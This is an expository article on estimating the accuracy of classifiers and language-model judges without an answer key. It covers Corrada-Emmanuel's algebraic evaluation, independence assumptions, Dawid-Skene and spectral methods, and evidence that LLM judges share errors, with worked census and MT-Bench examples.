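Adding a judge can lower the limit but never raise it, because the new judge may have used some label less often than anyone else. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues recommend panels large enough that a few failures are more likely than a failure of every judge at once. The NTQR documentation says that with three judges the alarm will sound as long as one of them is behaving correctly. That is too strong, because the alarm should stay silent when all three judges are good, and it can also stay silent when only one is. Gemini Pro and Mistral had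 the same totals on the arithmetic. A panel of these two and Claude Haiku has a limit of (135 + 27)/281, or 58%, so an alarm set at 50% is silent, even though Claude Haiku meets the standard and the other two caught 11% and 9% of the bad solutions.

When the alarm sounds, it doesn't identify the judge at fault. Running it on every pair narrows things down somewhat. If Judge A sets it off with B and with C, but B and C don't set it off together, then either A falls short or both B and C do. A may be the only good judge of the three, even though it is in both pairs that set off the alarm. GPT-4-Turbo is in A's position when the other two judges are Mistral and Gemini Pro. All three fall short of 50% on one label, but GPT-4-Turbo comes by far the closest, with 48% on good solutions, while the other two get 11% and 9% on bad ones. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare the alarm to a smoke detector,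 which signals a possible fire without showing what caused it or how to put it out.

### When the answer key is the suspect

The alarm depends on the assumption that each item has exactly one correct label. If that is false, the alarm can sound even when every judge is doing a reasonable job. For instance, two chatbot answers may be good in different ways, with no fact that settles which is better.

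Even where correct labels exist, the answer key may contain human errors. A user who doubts a key can treat it as one more judge and apply the same rules. For the 25 MT-Bench comparisons, the key came from a vote among human experts, with each tie vote counted as half a vote for each answer. The benchmark's creators matched that key on 14 comparisons and differed on 11, so they were right 56% of the time if the key is correct. Without that assumption, a user can conclude only that the creators and the experts made at least 11 errors between them, and the creators may have made all, some or none of those 11. The two therefore can't both have been right more than 78% of the time.

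*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that on the full benchmark, counting only votes that were not ties, human experts agreed with each other on 81% of comparisons and GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85%. The experts therefore disagreed with each other on 19%. If every comparison has a right answer, two experts' error rates add up to at least 19% on average, so the average expert is wrong at least 9.5% of the time. The error rates of GPT-4 and a human add up to at least 15%, but these figures don't show how much of that is GPT-4's error.

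These figures put the experts' average accuracy at no more than 90.5%, and it could be much lower. Two people who vote by tossing coins agree on half the comparisons. The disagreement rule would put their average accuracy at no more than 75%, although coin tosses are right only half the time on average. One common correction for chance measures how far the agreement rate has risen from the chance rate towards 100%, which turns 81% into 62%. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. They argue that raw agreement, which people usually use to validate judges, systematically overstates how well the judges tell good answers from bad.

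Scoring a person the same way as the models gives a fairer comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) does this for three software engineering benchmarks, where the reference is a pool of human ratings. On whether a programmer's note explains the reason for a code change, GPT-4 seemed to have an advantage on contested items, but the advantage shrank once the researchers also scored a person whose ratings were left out of the pool. On a question about the content of code summaries, the model's lead remained, but a human judge showed a gap of similar size when the researchers selected items by how much the raters disagreed. They conclude that neither result establishes that models judge contested items better than a person does, and they recommend keeping human review for those items.

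Corrada-Emmanuel proposes a reporting standard for answer keys built by experts who disagree. As well as an agreement rate, the publisher would state the highest accuracy that all the experts could have on every label, given their disagreements. This usefully turns "we agree 80% of the time" into a statement about errors. But experts who agree because they all learned the same mistake from the same textbook could still report 100%.

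## Estimating accuracy from three judges that err independently

The counting checks and the alarm assume nothing about how judges make mistakes, so they can reject evaluations but can't narrow the possibilities to one. To return actual accuracies, an evaluator needs a further assumption, usually *error independence*, which means that among items with the same correct label, a mistake by one judge doesn't change the probability of a mistake by another. Under this assumption, if one judge wrongly fails 20% of the good answers and another wrongly fails 30%, both wrongly fail 6% of them.

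When three judges err independently and there are two labels, the response counts narrow the prevalence of each label and the six accuracies (one for each judge on each label) to two possible solutions.

### How agreement reveals accuracy

Judges whose errors are independent still agree more often than chance, because each judge's answers tend to match the same correct labels. Suppose half the items should pass and half should fail, and two judges are each right on 80% of both kinds. Each judge passes half the items, so if their answers were unrelated, both would pass the same item 25% of the time. Instead, they both pass 64% of the good items and 4% of the bad ones, which is 34% of all items. The extra 9 percentage points arise only because both judges can tell good items from bad.

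This excess is the *covariance* of the two judges' answers. For labels a and b, it is the share of items that both judges labelled a, minus the product of the shares that each judge labelled a. Computing it doesn't require an answer key.

How large it is depends on how well each judge separates the labels. Define a judge's *strength* as

s = label accuracy on a + label accuracy on b − 1

A perfect judge has a strength of 1, and a judge that is always wrong has −1. A coin tosser has zero, and so does a judge that passes everything, since its accuracies are 100% and 0%. (Medical statisticians call this quantity Youden's index.) If p is the prevalence of a, then under error independence the covariance of Judges 1 and 2 is

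c₁₂ = p(1 − p) × s₁ × s₂

In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, as it should be.

To see why, compare how often a judge answers a on each kind of item with how often it does so overall. Its rate is (1 − p)s above its overall rate on a-items and ps below it on b-items. Because the judges err independently, we can multiply the two judges' deviations within each kind of item, which gives (1 − p)²s₁s₂ on a-items and p²s₁s₂ on b-items. The average of these products, weighted by p and 1 − p, is p(1 − p)s₁s₂.

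A third judge supplies two more covariances, c₁₃ and c₂₃. Multiplying the two that involve Judge 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't cancels the other judges' strengths:

s₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / (c₂₃ × p(1 − p))

If Judge 1 often agrees with each of the other two judges, but they agree with each other much less often, Judge 1 must be the most accurate of the three.

The prevalence is still missing. It comes from the *third moment* t, the average over all items of the product of three deviations, one per judge. Each deviation is 1 if the judge answered a and 0 if it answered b, minus the share of items that judge labelled a. The argument used for pairs now gives

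t = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × s₁ × s₂ × s₃

Squaring t and dividing by the product of the three covariances removes the strengths, and the result rearranges to

p(1 − p) = 1 / (4 + t² / (c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃))

Everything on the right-hand side is observable. If r₁ is the share of items that Judge 1 labelled a, substitution gives its accuracy as r₁ + (1 − p)s₁ on a and 1 − r₁ + ps₁ on b.

This method needs at least three judges. Two judges have four response combinations, whose shares must add up to 100%, so they give only three free numbers for five unknowns (the prevalence and two accuracies per judge). Three judges give seven free numbers for seven unknowns. The formulas don't work if any judge has zero strength, because then at least two of the covariances are zero.

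### Why two solutions remain

p(1 − p) has the same value for a prevalence of 10% as for 90%, and no analysis of the responses can determine which prevalence is correct. This is because reversing every label in an answer key leaves the responses unchanged, and if the errors were independent under the old key, they are also independent under the new one. The reversal changes the prevalence of a from p to 1 − p, each judge's accuracy on a to one minus its old accuracy on b, and the sign of every strength.

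Choosing between the two solutions requires information beyond the responses. Corrada-Emmanuel picks the solution in which the six label accuracies have the larger total, which assumes that the judges' strengths add up to more than zero. This assumption is weaker than the condition in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the classic argument for majority voting, which requires every juror to be right more than half the time on both kinds of question. Rough knowledge of the prevalence or a few trusted answers would also be enough to choose.

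### Twenty thousand census records

Corrada-Emmanuel tested the method on records from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. The task was to decide from a person's other details whether they had a job. Here a means no job and b means a job.

The judges were four small neural networks, designed to err as independently as possible rather than to be accurate. Each was trained on separate records and given a different three of the 13 available details, such as marital status or citizenship. This division of the details was chosen from about 100 random ones. The networks were mediocre, with label accuracies around 65%.

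In one test of 20,000 records, three of the networks answered as follows. The last two columns compare the true number of a-items in each combination with the number that the three-judge solution assigns to it.

| Answers of Judges 1, 2, 3 | Records | Truly a | Estimated a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, a | 568 | 424 | 399 |
| a, a, b | 553 | 168 | 133 |
| a, b, a | 649 | 283 | 253 |
| b, a, a | 1,813 | 415 | 416 |
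| b, b, a | 3,534 | 252 | 264 |
| b, a, b | 3,607 | 194 | 139 |
| a, b, b | 1,068 | 129 | 84 |
| b, b, b | 8,208 | 135 | 88 |

The calculation uses only the "Records" column. Judge 1 answered a on 14.19% of the records, Judge 2 on 32.71% and Judge 3 on 32.82%. Judges 1 and 2 both answered a on 5.61% of the records, compared with the 4.64% expected if their answers were unrelated, so c₁₂ is about 0.00964. The same calculation gives 0.01428 for c₁₃ and 0.01171 for c₂₃. The third moment is 0.00367.

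Then t² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) is about 8.37, so p(1 − p) is 1/12.37, or 0.0809, and p is either 8.9% or 91.1%. With the smaller value, the strengths are 0.38, 0.31 and 0.46. The larger value makes all three negative, and would mean that the networks were right on only 11%, 30% and 29% of the a-items. (The formula printed in the paper gives 91.1%. The other solution requires a plus sign in place of its minus.)

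| | Truth | Three-judge solution | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of a-items | 2,000 | 1,775 | 3,583 |
| Judge 1, accuracy on a | 50.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| Judge 2, accuracy on a | 60.1% | 61.2% | 81.9% |
| Judge 3, accuracy on a | 68.7% | 75.0% | 84.6% |
| Judge 1, accuracy on b | 89.8% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| Judge 2, accuracy on b | 70.3% | 70.1% | 78.0% |
| Judge 3, accuracy on b | 71.2% | 71.3% | 78.5% |

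The paper's own estimates, rounded for each combination, add up to 1,776 a-items. Five of the six estimated accuracies are within about a point of the true values. The estimate of Judge 3's accuracy on a-items is off by six points, and the method underestimates the number of a-items by about a ninth.

### What majority voting gets wrong

Majority voting always passes the counting checks, but the answer key it produces can be far from the real one. For the census records, its key contains 3,583 a-items, nearly 80% more than the real key has.

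This is because a-items were rare and two of the judges often gave false a's. Judges 2 and 3 each labelled nearly 30% of the 18,000 b-items as a. If their errors were independent, they would both mislabel about 1,540 of the same items, and they both mislabelled 1,542. The majority is wrong on each of these items whatever Judge 1 answers. An evaluator that treats the majority answer as correct therefore counts Judges 2 and 3 as right on all 1,542, and counts Judge 1 as wrong on the 1,398 that it labelled correctly.

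Grading judges against their majority vote overstates their accuracy even when neither label is rare, because each judge's own vote counts toward the majority. Suppose three independent judges are each right with probability q on both labels. A judge differs from the majority only when the other two both disagree with it, which happens with probability q(1 − q), so its grade is 1 − q(1 − q). Judges who guess by coin toss get 75%, and judges who are right 73% of the time get 80%.

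That matches a test by Corrada-Emmanuel on 1,000 items from two-norm, an artificial dataset. The three judges' true label accuracies ranged from 71% to 74%. The three-judge solution estimated them at 69% to 77%, and majority voting at 79% to 82%. There were 400 a-items; the three-judge solution estimated 362, and majority voting counted 443.

The advantage is less clear on harder data. Of 1,000 records from UCI Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, 400 were a-items. The solution estimated 211 and majority voting estimated 538. Corrada-Emmanuel presents this as a success because the solution estimated the judges' performance better. That is true for label b, but for label a the solution estimated the second judge's accuracy at 80%, while majority voting estimated 58% and the true figure was 55.5%.

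The solution can also improve the labels themselves. In the census test, it correctly estimates that when two judges answered a and one answered b, most records are b, whichever judge answered b. Following the majority on every record would produce 3,003 wrong labels. Following the solution's estimates, which means answering a only when all three judges did, would produce 1,720. That is a big improvement on majority voting but a modest one on answering b every time, which would produce 2,000. The solution also predicts its own number of wrong labels, at about 1,550, whereas majority voting always predicts zero.

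### From doctors to algebra

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, the ancestor of most later ones, takes doctors who assess the same patients and estimates how often each doctor gives each answer for each true condition. It starts from a guess at the correct labels, calculates the doctors' accuracies as if the guess were right, uses those accuracies to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Each label is a probability, so disagreeing with reliable colleagues lowers a doctor's estimated accuracy even when it isn't certain who was right. The method works with any number of labels and can handle missing answers, but it may settle on a poor solution if the starting guess is bad.

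In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how to evaluate two medical tests when no perfect test exists. Using both tests on one group of patients leaves too many unknowns, so they used two groups with different rates of disease. If each test is equally accurate in both groups and the tests' errors are independent, the results provide six independent numbers for estimating six unknowns. The same method would work for two model judges and two batches of answers, one known to be better, if each judge is equally accurate on both batches, which is doubtful when the better batch is also easier to grade.

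Parisi, Strino, Nadler and Kluger introduced the spectral method in 2014. They arranged the covariances between pairs of judges in a square table. Each entry off the diagonal is the product of two judges' strengths and a constant, so one number per judge is enough to calculate all of these entries. Standard matrix methods recover those numbers, which rank the judges by strength. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger extended the method in 2015 to estimate the prevalence and each judge's accuracy on each label.

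Corrada-Emmanuel describes the 2015 result as the natural counterpart of his own, but the two define independence differently. The statistical methods assume an unlimited supply of items and judges whose errors are independent in the long run, so their estimates approach the truth as the test grows. The algebraic method requires only that the errors on one finite test have exactly zero correlation. One of its two solutions is then exactly right, regardless of the test's size or how the items were chosen. It also has no settings and no starting guess. Because a real test contains a whole number of a-items, a fractional answer, such as the 1,774.9 behind the census estimate, proves that the errors were not exactly independent.

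The exact result is hard to use, though. Suppose a test has seven good items, and two judges pass five and four of them. For their errors to be independent on this test, the number of items they both pass would have to be 5 × 4 / 7, or about 2.86, which is impossible because it must be a whole number. Even on large tests, an error correlation of exactly zero would be a coincidence, and Corrada-Emmanuel reports that his 2023 experiments never produced one.

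In the census test, small departures from exact independence explain much of the six-point error for Judge 3. If the errors had been exactly independent, Judges 1 and 2 would both have answered a on 26 more records, and Judges 2 and 3 on 16 fewer. These differences are no larger than chance would normally produce among statistically independent judges. On a test of 200 similar records, the excess agreement between Judges 1 and 2 would be only two records, and chance would typically shift it by about two. Every version of the method therefore needs thousands of items when the judges are weak and the label is rare.

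### A dispute over the word "independent"

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derived a different solution for three judges. They look only at how often judges agree, and ignore which label they agree on. Let e₁ and e₂ be two judges' overall error rates and e₁₂ the share of items that both get wrong. Then

agreement rate = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

They call this an agreement equation. It is the relation between two judges' errors and their disagreements that appeared with the alarm, divided by the number of items. For judges with independent errors, they replace e₁₂ with e₁ × e₂, which gives

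2 × agreement rate − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three judges give three such equations, enough to solve for the three error rates if the judges are better than chance.

Corrada-Emmanuel says this solution is incorrect and that reviewers missed the mistake. His main argument, which is correct, is that e₁₂ doesn't equal e₁ × e₂ when errors are independent within each label. Suppose half the answers are good, and two lenient judges each err on 10% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. Each judge errs on 30% of all answers, so e₁ × e₂ is 9%. But they err together on 1% of the good answers and 25% of the bad ones, so e₁₂ is 13%. With three such judges, the formula would put each judge's error rate at 22% instead of 30%.

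But Platanios and colleagues make a different assumption. They define error rates over all items together and assume that errors are independent over that same full set. Under that assumption, e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂ by definition, and their solution is correct.

Corrada-Emmanuel's second argument concerns the square root in their formula. True error rates on a finite test are ratios of whole numbers, and he thinks the root could be such a ratio every time only by an extraordinary coincidence. But under their assumption it always is, because the number under the root is the product of the three left-hand sides above, which equals the square of (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)(1 − 2e₃). The root is irrational for the lenient judges because those judges break the assumption.

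The two kinds of independence predict values of e₁₂ that differ by p(1 − p) times the product of the two judges' gaps, where a judge's gap is its error rate on label a minus its error rate on label b. The predictions for a pair are equal if either judge errs equally often on both labels. This was nearly true for every pair in the census test, because only Judge 1 had a large gap. On those 20,000 records, the agreement formula gives error rates of 13.8%, 30.2% and 29.1%, and the three-judge solution gives 14.4%, 30.7% and 28.4%. The true rates are 14.2%, 30.7% and 29.1%, so the two methods are about equally accurate here.

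Corrada-Emmanuel's version is safer for grading by language models. Some model judges pass almost everything and others fail almost everything, as the graders of PaLM 2's arithmetic did, so a judge's accuracy on correct answers often differs greatly from its accuracy on wrong ones. The agreement formula also doesn't estimate prevalence or a judge's accuracy on each label.

Platanios and colleagues didn't expect errors to be independent in most applications. Their more general method picks the set of error rates closest to independence among all those that fit the agreement equations. They developed it partly for NELL, a program that learns to sort noun phrases into categories such as fruit or city. One of its classifiers uses the spelling of a phrase, and another uses the words around it. On two real datasets, the estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies.

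### Panels of language models

Researchers now apply the same family of methods to language-model judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces this work to Dawid and Skene and cites newer methods such as CARE, which models the judges' biases and correlations without labels. In the paper's experiments, where some correct answers are available, adjusting the scores of the whole panel usually works better than using those answers to drop the least accurate judges. This fits the algebra above, in which even a weak judge helps to measure the others.

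Dawid and Skene's method can also show which individual verdicts to doubt. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits it to a panel's pass or fail verdicts and computes how uncertain each item's label remains, given each judge's estimated error rates. A simpler measure uses only how evenly the panel split, so it is zero for every unanimous panel, even one that is wrong, and the same for all two-to-one splits. Among the census judges, though, two such splits leave different amounts of uncertainty. When Judges 1 and 3 answered a and Judge 2 answered b, the three-judge solution gives a 39% chance that the record is a. When only Judge 3 answered a, the chance is 7%.

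The choice between mirror-image solutions doesn't affect this use, because an item with a 39% chance of being a is exactly as uncertain as one with a 61% chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* picks the solution that agrees better with the majority vote, and notes that swapping the labels would leave the uncertainty unchanged. The choice does matter for an evaluator that reports accuracies, because the wrong solution makes good judges look bad.

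For ratings on a scale with K points, Dawid and Skene's method treats the true quality of an answer as one of K classes and estimates K(K − 1) numbers for each judge, or 20 on a five-point scale. *AGORA* (2026) compares this with its own method, which treats quality as continuous. Dawid and Skene's model is correct if quality comes in classes. If quality is continuous, their method has a minimum loss that additional items cannot remove, and the paper proves that its own method has a lower loss by that amount on large sets.

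The minimum loss arises because a class then contains answers of different quality. Every judge is more likely to give a four to an answer near the top of the "three out of five" class. When several do, their errors coincide, even if the judges have never seen each other's ratings and have nothing in common except the answer they are rating.

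## Checking the assumptions behind an accuracy estimate

When judges share mistakes, the three-judge formula can return wrong accuracies that look reasonable. Suppose 500 items deserve a pass and 500 deserve a fail, and three judges are each right on 80% of both kinds. Judge 3 errs independently of the other two, but Judges 1 and 2 tend to make the same mistakes. Judges 1 and 2 each wrongly fail 100 of the good items. If their errors were independent, they would both fail about 20 of the same good items, but they both fail 60. They also both wrongly pass 60 of the same bad items.

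The *error correlation* of two judges on a label is the share of items with that correct label that both judges get wrong, minus the product of their error rates on those items. Here it is 60/500 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08. It is a covariance, so it doesn't run from −1 to 1. For two judges with 80% accuracy, its maximum is 0.16, reached when they always err together.

An evaluator sees only the responses. Judges 1 and 2 both passed 420 items, which are 360 good ones and 60 bad ones. Each judge passed half of all items, so the covariance of their answers is 0.42 − 0.25 = 0.17. Each of them and Judge 3 both passed 340 items, which gives 0.09. The third moment is zero, so the formula correctly puts the prevalence of pass at 50%. The strengths come out wrong:

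- Judges 1 and 2: s² = 0.17 × 0.09 / (0.09 × 0.25) = 0.68, so s = 0.82
- Judge 3: s² = 0.09 × 0.09 / (0.17 × 0.25) = 0.19, so s = 0.44

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80% | 91% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 91% |
| Judge 3 | 80% | 72% |

A user who kept the two judges that look best on this evidence would drop the only one whose errors are independent. The counting checks don't help, because under one possible answer key, Judges 1 and 2 each get 456 of every 500 items right and Judge 3 gets 360.

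Even two copies of the same model would go undetected. If Judge 2 repeated Judge 1's answers, the formula would estimate that both are 100% accurate and that Judge 3 is 68% accurate.

### The algebraic method's own warning

Corrada-Emmanuel claims that his algebraic method can warn users when its assumption that the judges' errors are independent fails. The formula's square roots often produce irrational numbers, but any proportion on a finite test must be a ratio of whole numbers. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, he proves that an irrational prevalence can occur only if the judges' errors were correlated on the test. He also states that a rational result doesn't prove independence.

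The proof is correct, but the warning is nearly useless in practice. It almost always appears, because errors are almost never exactly independent on a finite test. It appeared even in the successful two-norm test, where the estimate of the first judge's accuracy on label a was good (76.4%, against a true value of 74.3%) but contained the irrational square root of 657,031,321. An irrational estimate shows that the error correlation wasn't exactly zero, but it doesn't show whether the correlation was 0.001 or 0.08, which is what a user needs to know.

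The warning can also fail to appear when it is needed. It does appear for the three judges above if the user checks the accuracies as well as the prevalence, because 91% is rounded from (5 + √17)/10. But if the error correlation of Judges 1 and 2 were 0.07 instead of 0.08, the formula would return exactly 90%, 90% and 72.5%, with no square roots left over.

One set of responses from three judges on a test of 8,000 items fits two different answer keys. Under the first, all three judges are right 80% of the time and two of them share errors. Under the second, their accuracies are 90%, 90% and 72.5% and their errors are exactly independent. The count of each of the eight response combinations is the same under both keys, so no method that uses only those counts can distinguish them. Judges with 80% accuracy are far from random, although Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that a rational prevalence from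 correlated judges is related to random performance.

An impossible result is more informative when it is impossible for a stronger reason. In one test on the UCI Adult income data, Corrada-Emmanuel found that the equation for the prevalence had no real solution. Whether this can happen in the three-judge formula depends on the sign of the product of the three covariances, c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃.

If the product is positive, the prevalence is between 0 and 100%. If it is negative, there is either no real solution or a prevalence outside that range. Apart from chance variation, independent judges can't produce a negative product, because each judge's strength enters it twice. A user can therefore run this check by looking at the signs of the three factors in the product.

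In the failed UCI Adult test, the first judge was barely better than chance, with accuracies of 67% on label a and 44% on label b. Independent errors would have given its answers a covariance of about +0.012 with the second judge's. The paper's majority-vote figures imply that the observed covariance was about −0.006. (The error correlations printed for label b would have made it positive. They are identical to those printed for the two-norm test, so they look miscopied.)

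An accuracy estimate outside 0 to 100% is another useful signal. NTQR's test with three language models from different companies estimated Mistral's accuracy at 103.6%. Mistral caught 26 bad solutions, and GPT-4-Turbo caught all 26 of them, when independence would predict about 23. The error correlation between the two models on bad solutions was therefore as high as it could be, given how many each caught, even though it was only about 0.012. This was the largest error correlation in the panel, and the NTQR documentation cites its small size as success at finding uncorrelated judges.

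Three extra items had such a large effect because the judges were weak. With independent errors, the covariance of the two models' answers would have been about 0.004, and shared errors added 0.008. Whether an error correlation is large depends on how it compares with p(1 − p) × s₁ × s₂, the covariance that independent judges would show. For the three 80% judges that covariance is 0.09, so an error correlation of 0.012 would have changed little.

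An overlap as complete as Mistral's and GPT-4-Turbo's would also occur by chance about one time in 25. So although an impossible accuracy estimate is unusable, it doesn't show that the judges have a lasting tendency to err together.

These signals also miss the most worrying case, in which reasonably good judges share mistakes. Their answers then agree more, so all three covariances stay positive and the prevalence looks normal. The two copies of one model got estimated accuracies of exactly 100%, which is still within the range.

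### What a fourth judge adds

Testing an assumption requires more observations than unknowns. With two labels and N judges whose errors are independent, there are 2ᴺ − 1 free observations and 2N + 1 unknowns.

| Judges | Free numbers | Unknowns | Left over for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 20 |

With three judges, any solution whose values are possible reproduces the observed counts exactly, even if the judges' errors were not independent. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the errors were independent.

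Randomizing the answer labels makes the prevalence nearly known, but it doesn't free up a number for checking the assumptions. NTQR's guide to grading language models recommends this procedure, which randomly assigns the two possible answers to each question to labels a and b. On a large test, about half the correct answers then have label a. But every judge also answers a about half the time, and the third moment is close to zero, whatever errors the judges make, so those numbers no longer carry any information. Only three covariances remain, and all three are needed to find the judges' three strengths.

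A fourth judge makes a real test possible. There are three ways to divide four judges into two pairs. If their errors are independent, multiplying the two pairs' covariances always gives the same result, since each judge's strength appears once:

c₁₂ × c₃₄ = c₁₃ × c₂₄ = c₁₄ × c₂₃

These two equalities account for two of the six spare numbers. The third moments provide three more tests and the fourth moment provides one.

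If the example has a fourth judge, also 80% accurate and independent of the others, c₁₂ is still 0.17 and every other covariance is 0.09. Then c₁₂c₃₄ is 0.0153, while c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ are both 0.0081. If all the judges erred independently, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance on 1,000 items. On 100 items it sometimes would, so a small test that detects no dependence isn't much reassurance.

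The gap shows that some judges share errors, but not which ones. The product that stands out contains both c₁₂ and c₃₄, and either could be too high. Two explanations fit:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Judges 1 and 2 | 80% | 91% |
| Accuracy of Judges 3 and 4 | 80% | 72% |
| Judges who share errors | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Error correlation | 0.08 | 0.042 |

Both explanations predict the same share of items for each of the 16 response combinations, so more items won't distinguish them. Adding a fifth, independent judge would, if only one pair of judges shares errors. The user could then leave out Judge 1 and compare the products for the other four, which would match under explanation A and differ under explanation B.

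Medical statisticians know this problem well from diagnostic tests, and Albert and Dodd drew attention to it in 2004. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that in simulation studies of the problem, models that assume different forms of dependence give substantially different accuracies and prevalences. With ten tests or fewer, it is typically very difficult to tell statistically which form is right, and few panels of model judges have more than ten members.

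Researchers therefore have to use background knowledge to decide which judges might share errors. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* compares four algorithms that search hospital records for cases of pneumonia. The researchers first fitted a model with independent errors. They then fitted one that let the algorithm based on diagnosis codes share errors with those based on the recorded indication and on radiology. They couldn't have estimated every possible correlation from the data. The four algorithms form six pairs, and each pair can have a different error correlation on each label, which makes twelve possible unknowns with only six spare numbers to estimate them from.

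### Mistakes that the whole panel shares

Comparing products of covariances can detect shared errors when only some judges share them. If all the judges share errors to the same degree, the products match and the assumption that their errors are independent appears to hold.

Suppose one item in eight is a trap, such as an elegant proof with a subtle mistake or a correct answer that looks absurd. Each judge is right on 90% of ordinary items but only 10% of traps, so each is right 7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 10% = 80% of the time overall. Within each type of item, the judges err independently.

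Suppose we make a false answer key by reversing the correct label of every trap. Against this key, every judge is right 90% of the time on every kind of item, and their errors are independent. The responses are exactly those that independent judges with 90% accuracy would give, so every test based on response counts will pass, whether there are four judges or four hundred. The evaluator will report 90%, but this is how often each judge gives the answer the panel tends to give.

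*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compares ways of determining a gene variant, explains that researchers can test for independence only if they have more than three tests, and that a general pattern of positive correlation would make every test look more accurate than it is. The study found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. Independent errors are plausible for laboratory methods that go wrong for different physical reasons, but there is less reason to expect them from language models, which learn from much the same text.

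### How often language models share errors

NTQR used models from different companies in the hope that differences in training would make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that idea on more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

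Most of those models are now old, but newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These agreement rates don't translate directly into error correlations between pass/fail judges. With only two labels, two judges who are both wrong must give the same answer, so the useful measure is how often they are wrong on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures this with the ordinary correlation coefficient, which would be 0.5 for Judges 1 and 2 in the worked example. The nine models, from seven companies, classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across the 36 pairs of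 models, the correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39.

The step from this average to "two effective votes" is a short formula. For k judges with average correlation φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Such a correlation can inflate an accuracy estimate. If three judges are each right 80% of the time on balanced labels and every pair has a correlation coefficient of 0.39, the three-judge formula would estimate each judge's accuracy at about 89%.

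Some of this correlation could arise because certain items are hard for everyone, or because the judges do worse on one label than another. The study checked both. Difficulty, measured by disagreement among 100 human annotators, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent voting, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely by difficulty. The errors were also correlated among items with the same correct label, which violates error independence as defined here.

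Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges of the same quality would be wrong on about 0.02%.

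Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes independence, labeled 70.7% of the items in this task correctly, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On a two-label task in the same study, it labeled 89.5% correctly, compared with 88.7% for the majority vote. So a violated assumption doesn't always make the labels worse. But the method can badly overestimate the judges' accuracies even when its labels are at least as good as a majority vote's.

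### Shared leniency and shared harshness

Shared errors often begin with a shared false belief. A judge with no reference answer has to rely on what it knows, so it tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without a key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its family that got 41% of the same questions right in multiple-choice form. It passed only 67% of the answers from a Llama model that got 51% right. Like Kim and colleagues, the researchers found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

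Several studies find that judges tend to err in the same direction as each other, though that direction differs between studies. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges gave higher scores on average than human experts did. But when several models graded essays in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), between 97% and 99.5% of each judge's errors were scores below the human one.

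Judges can share a bias toward one label and still make independent errors. Suppose two judges each pass half of all bad answers. If each passes a random half, a quarter of the bad answers pass both judges, and the three-judge formula still works because it allows for low accuracy on one label. The formula fails if both judges pass the same half, because their errors are then no longer independent.

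There is some reason to expect the judges to be too lenient on the same half. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines cases in which a model gave students' mathematical work more credit than experts did. This tended to happen when the reasoning looked plausible or the final answer was right, and in two cases the model identified the student's key mistake and still gave too high a score. Other models may well find the same solutions plausible. A user can't tell from the judges' average leniency whether they overrate the same solutions, because the average is the same either way.

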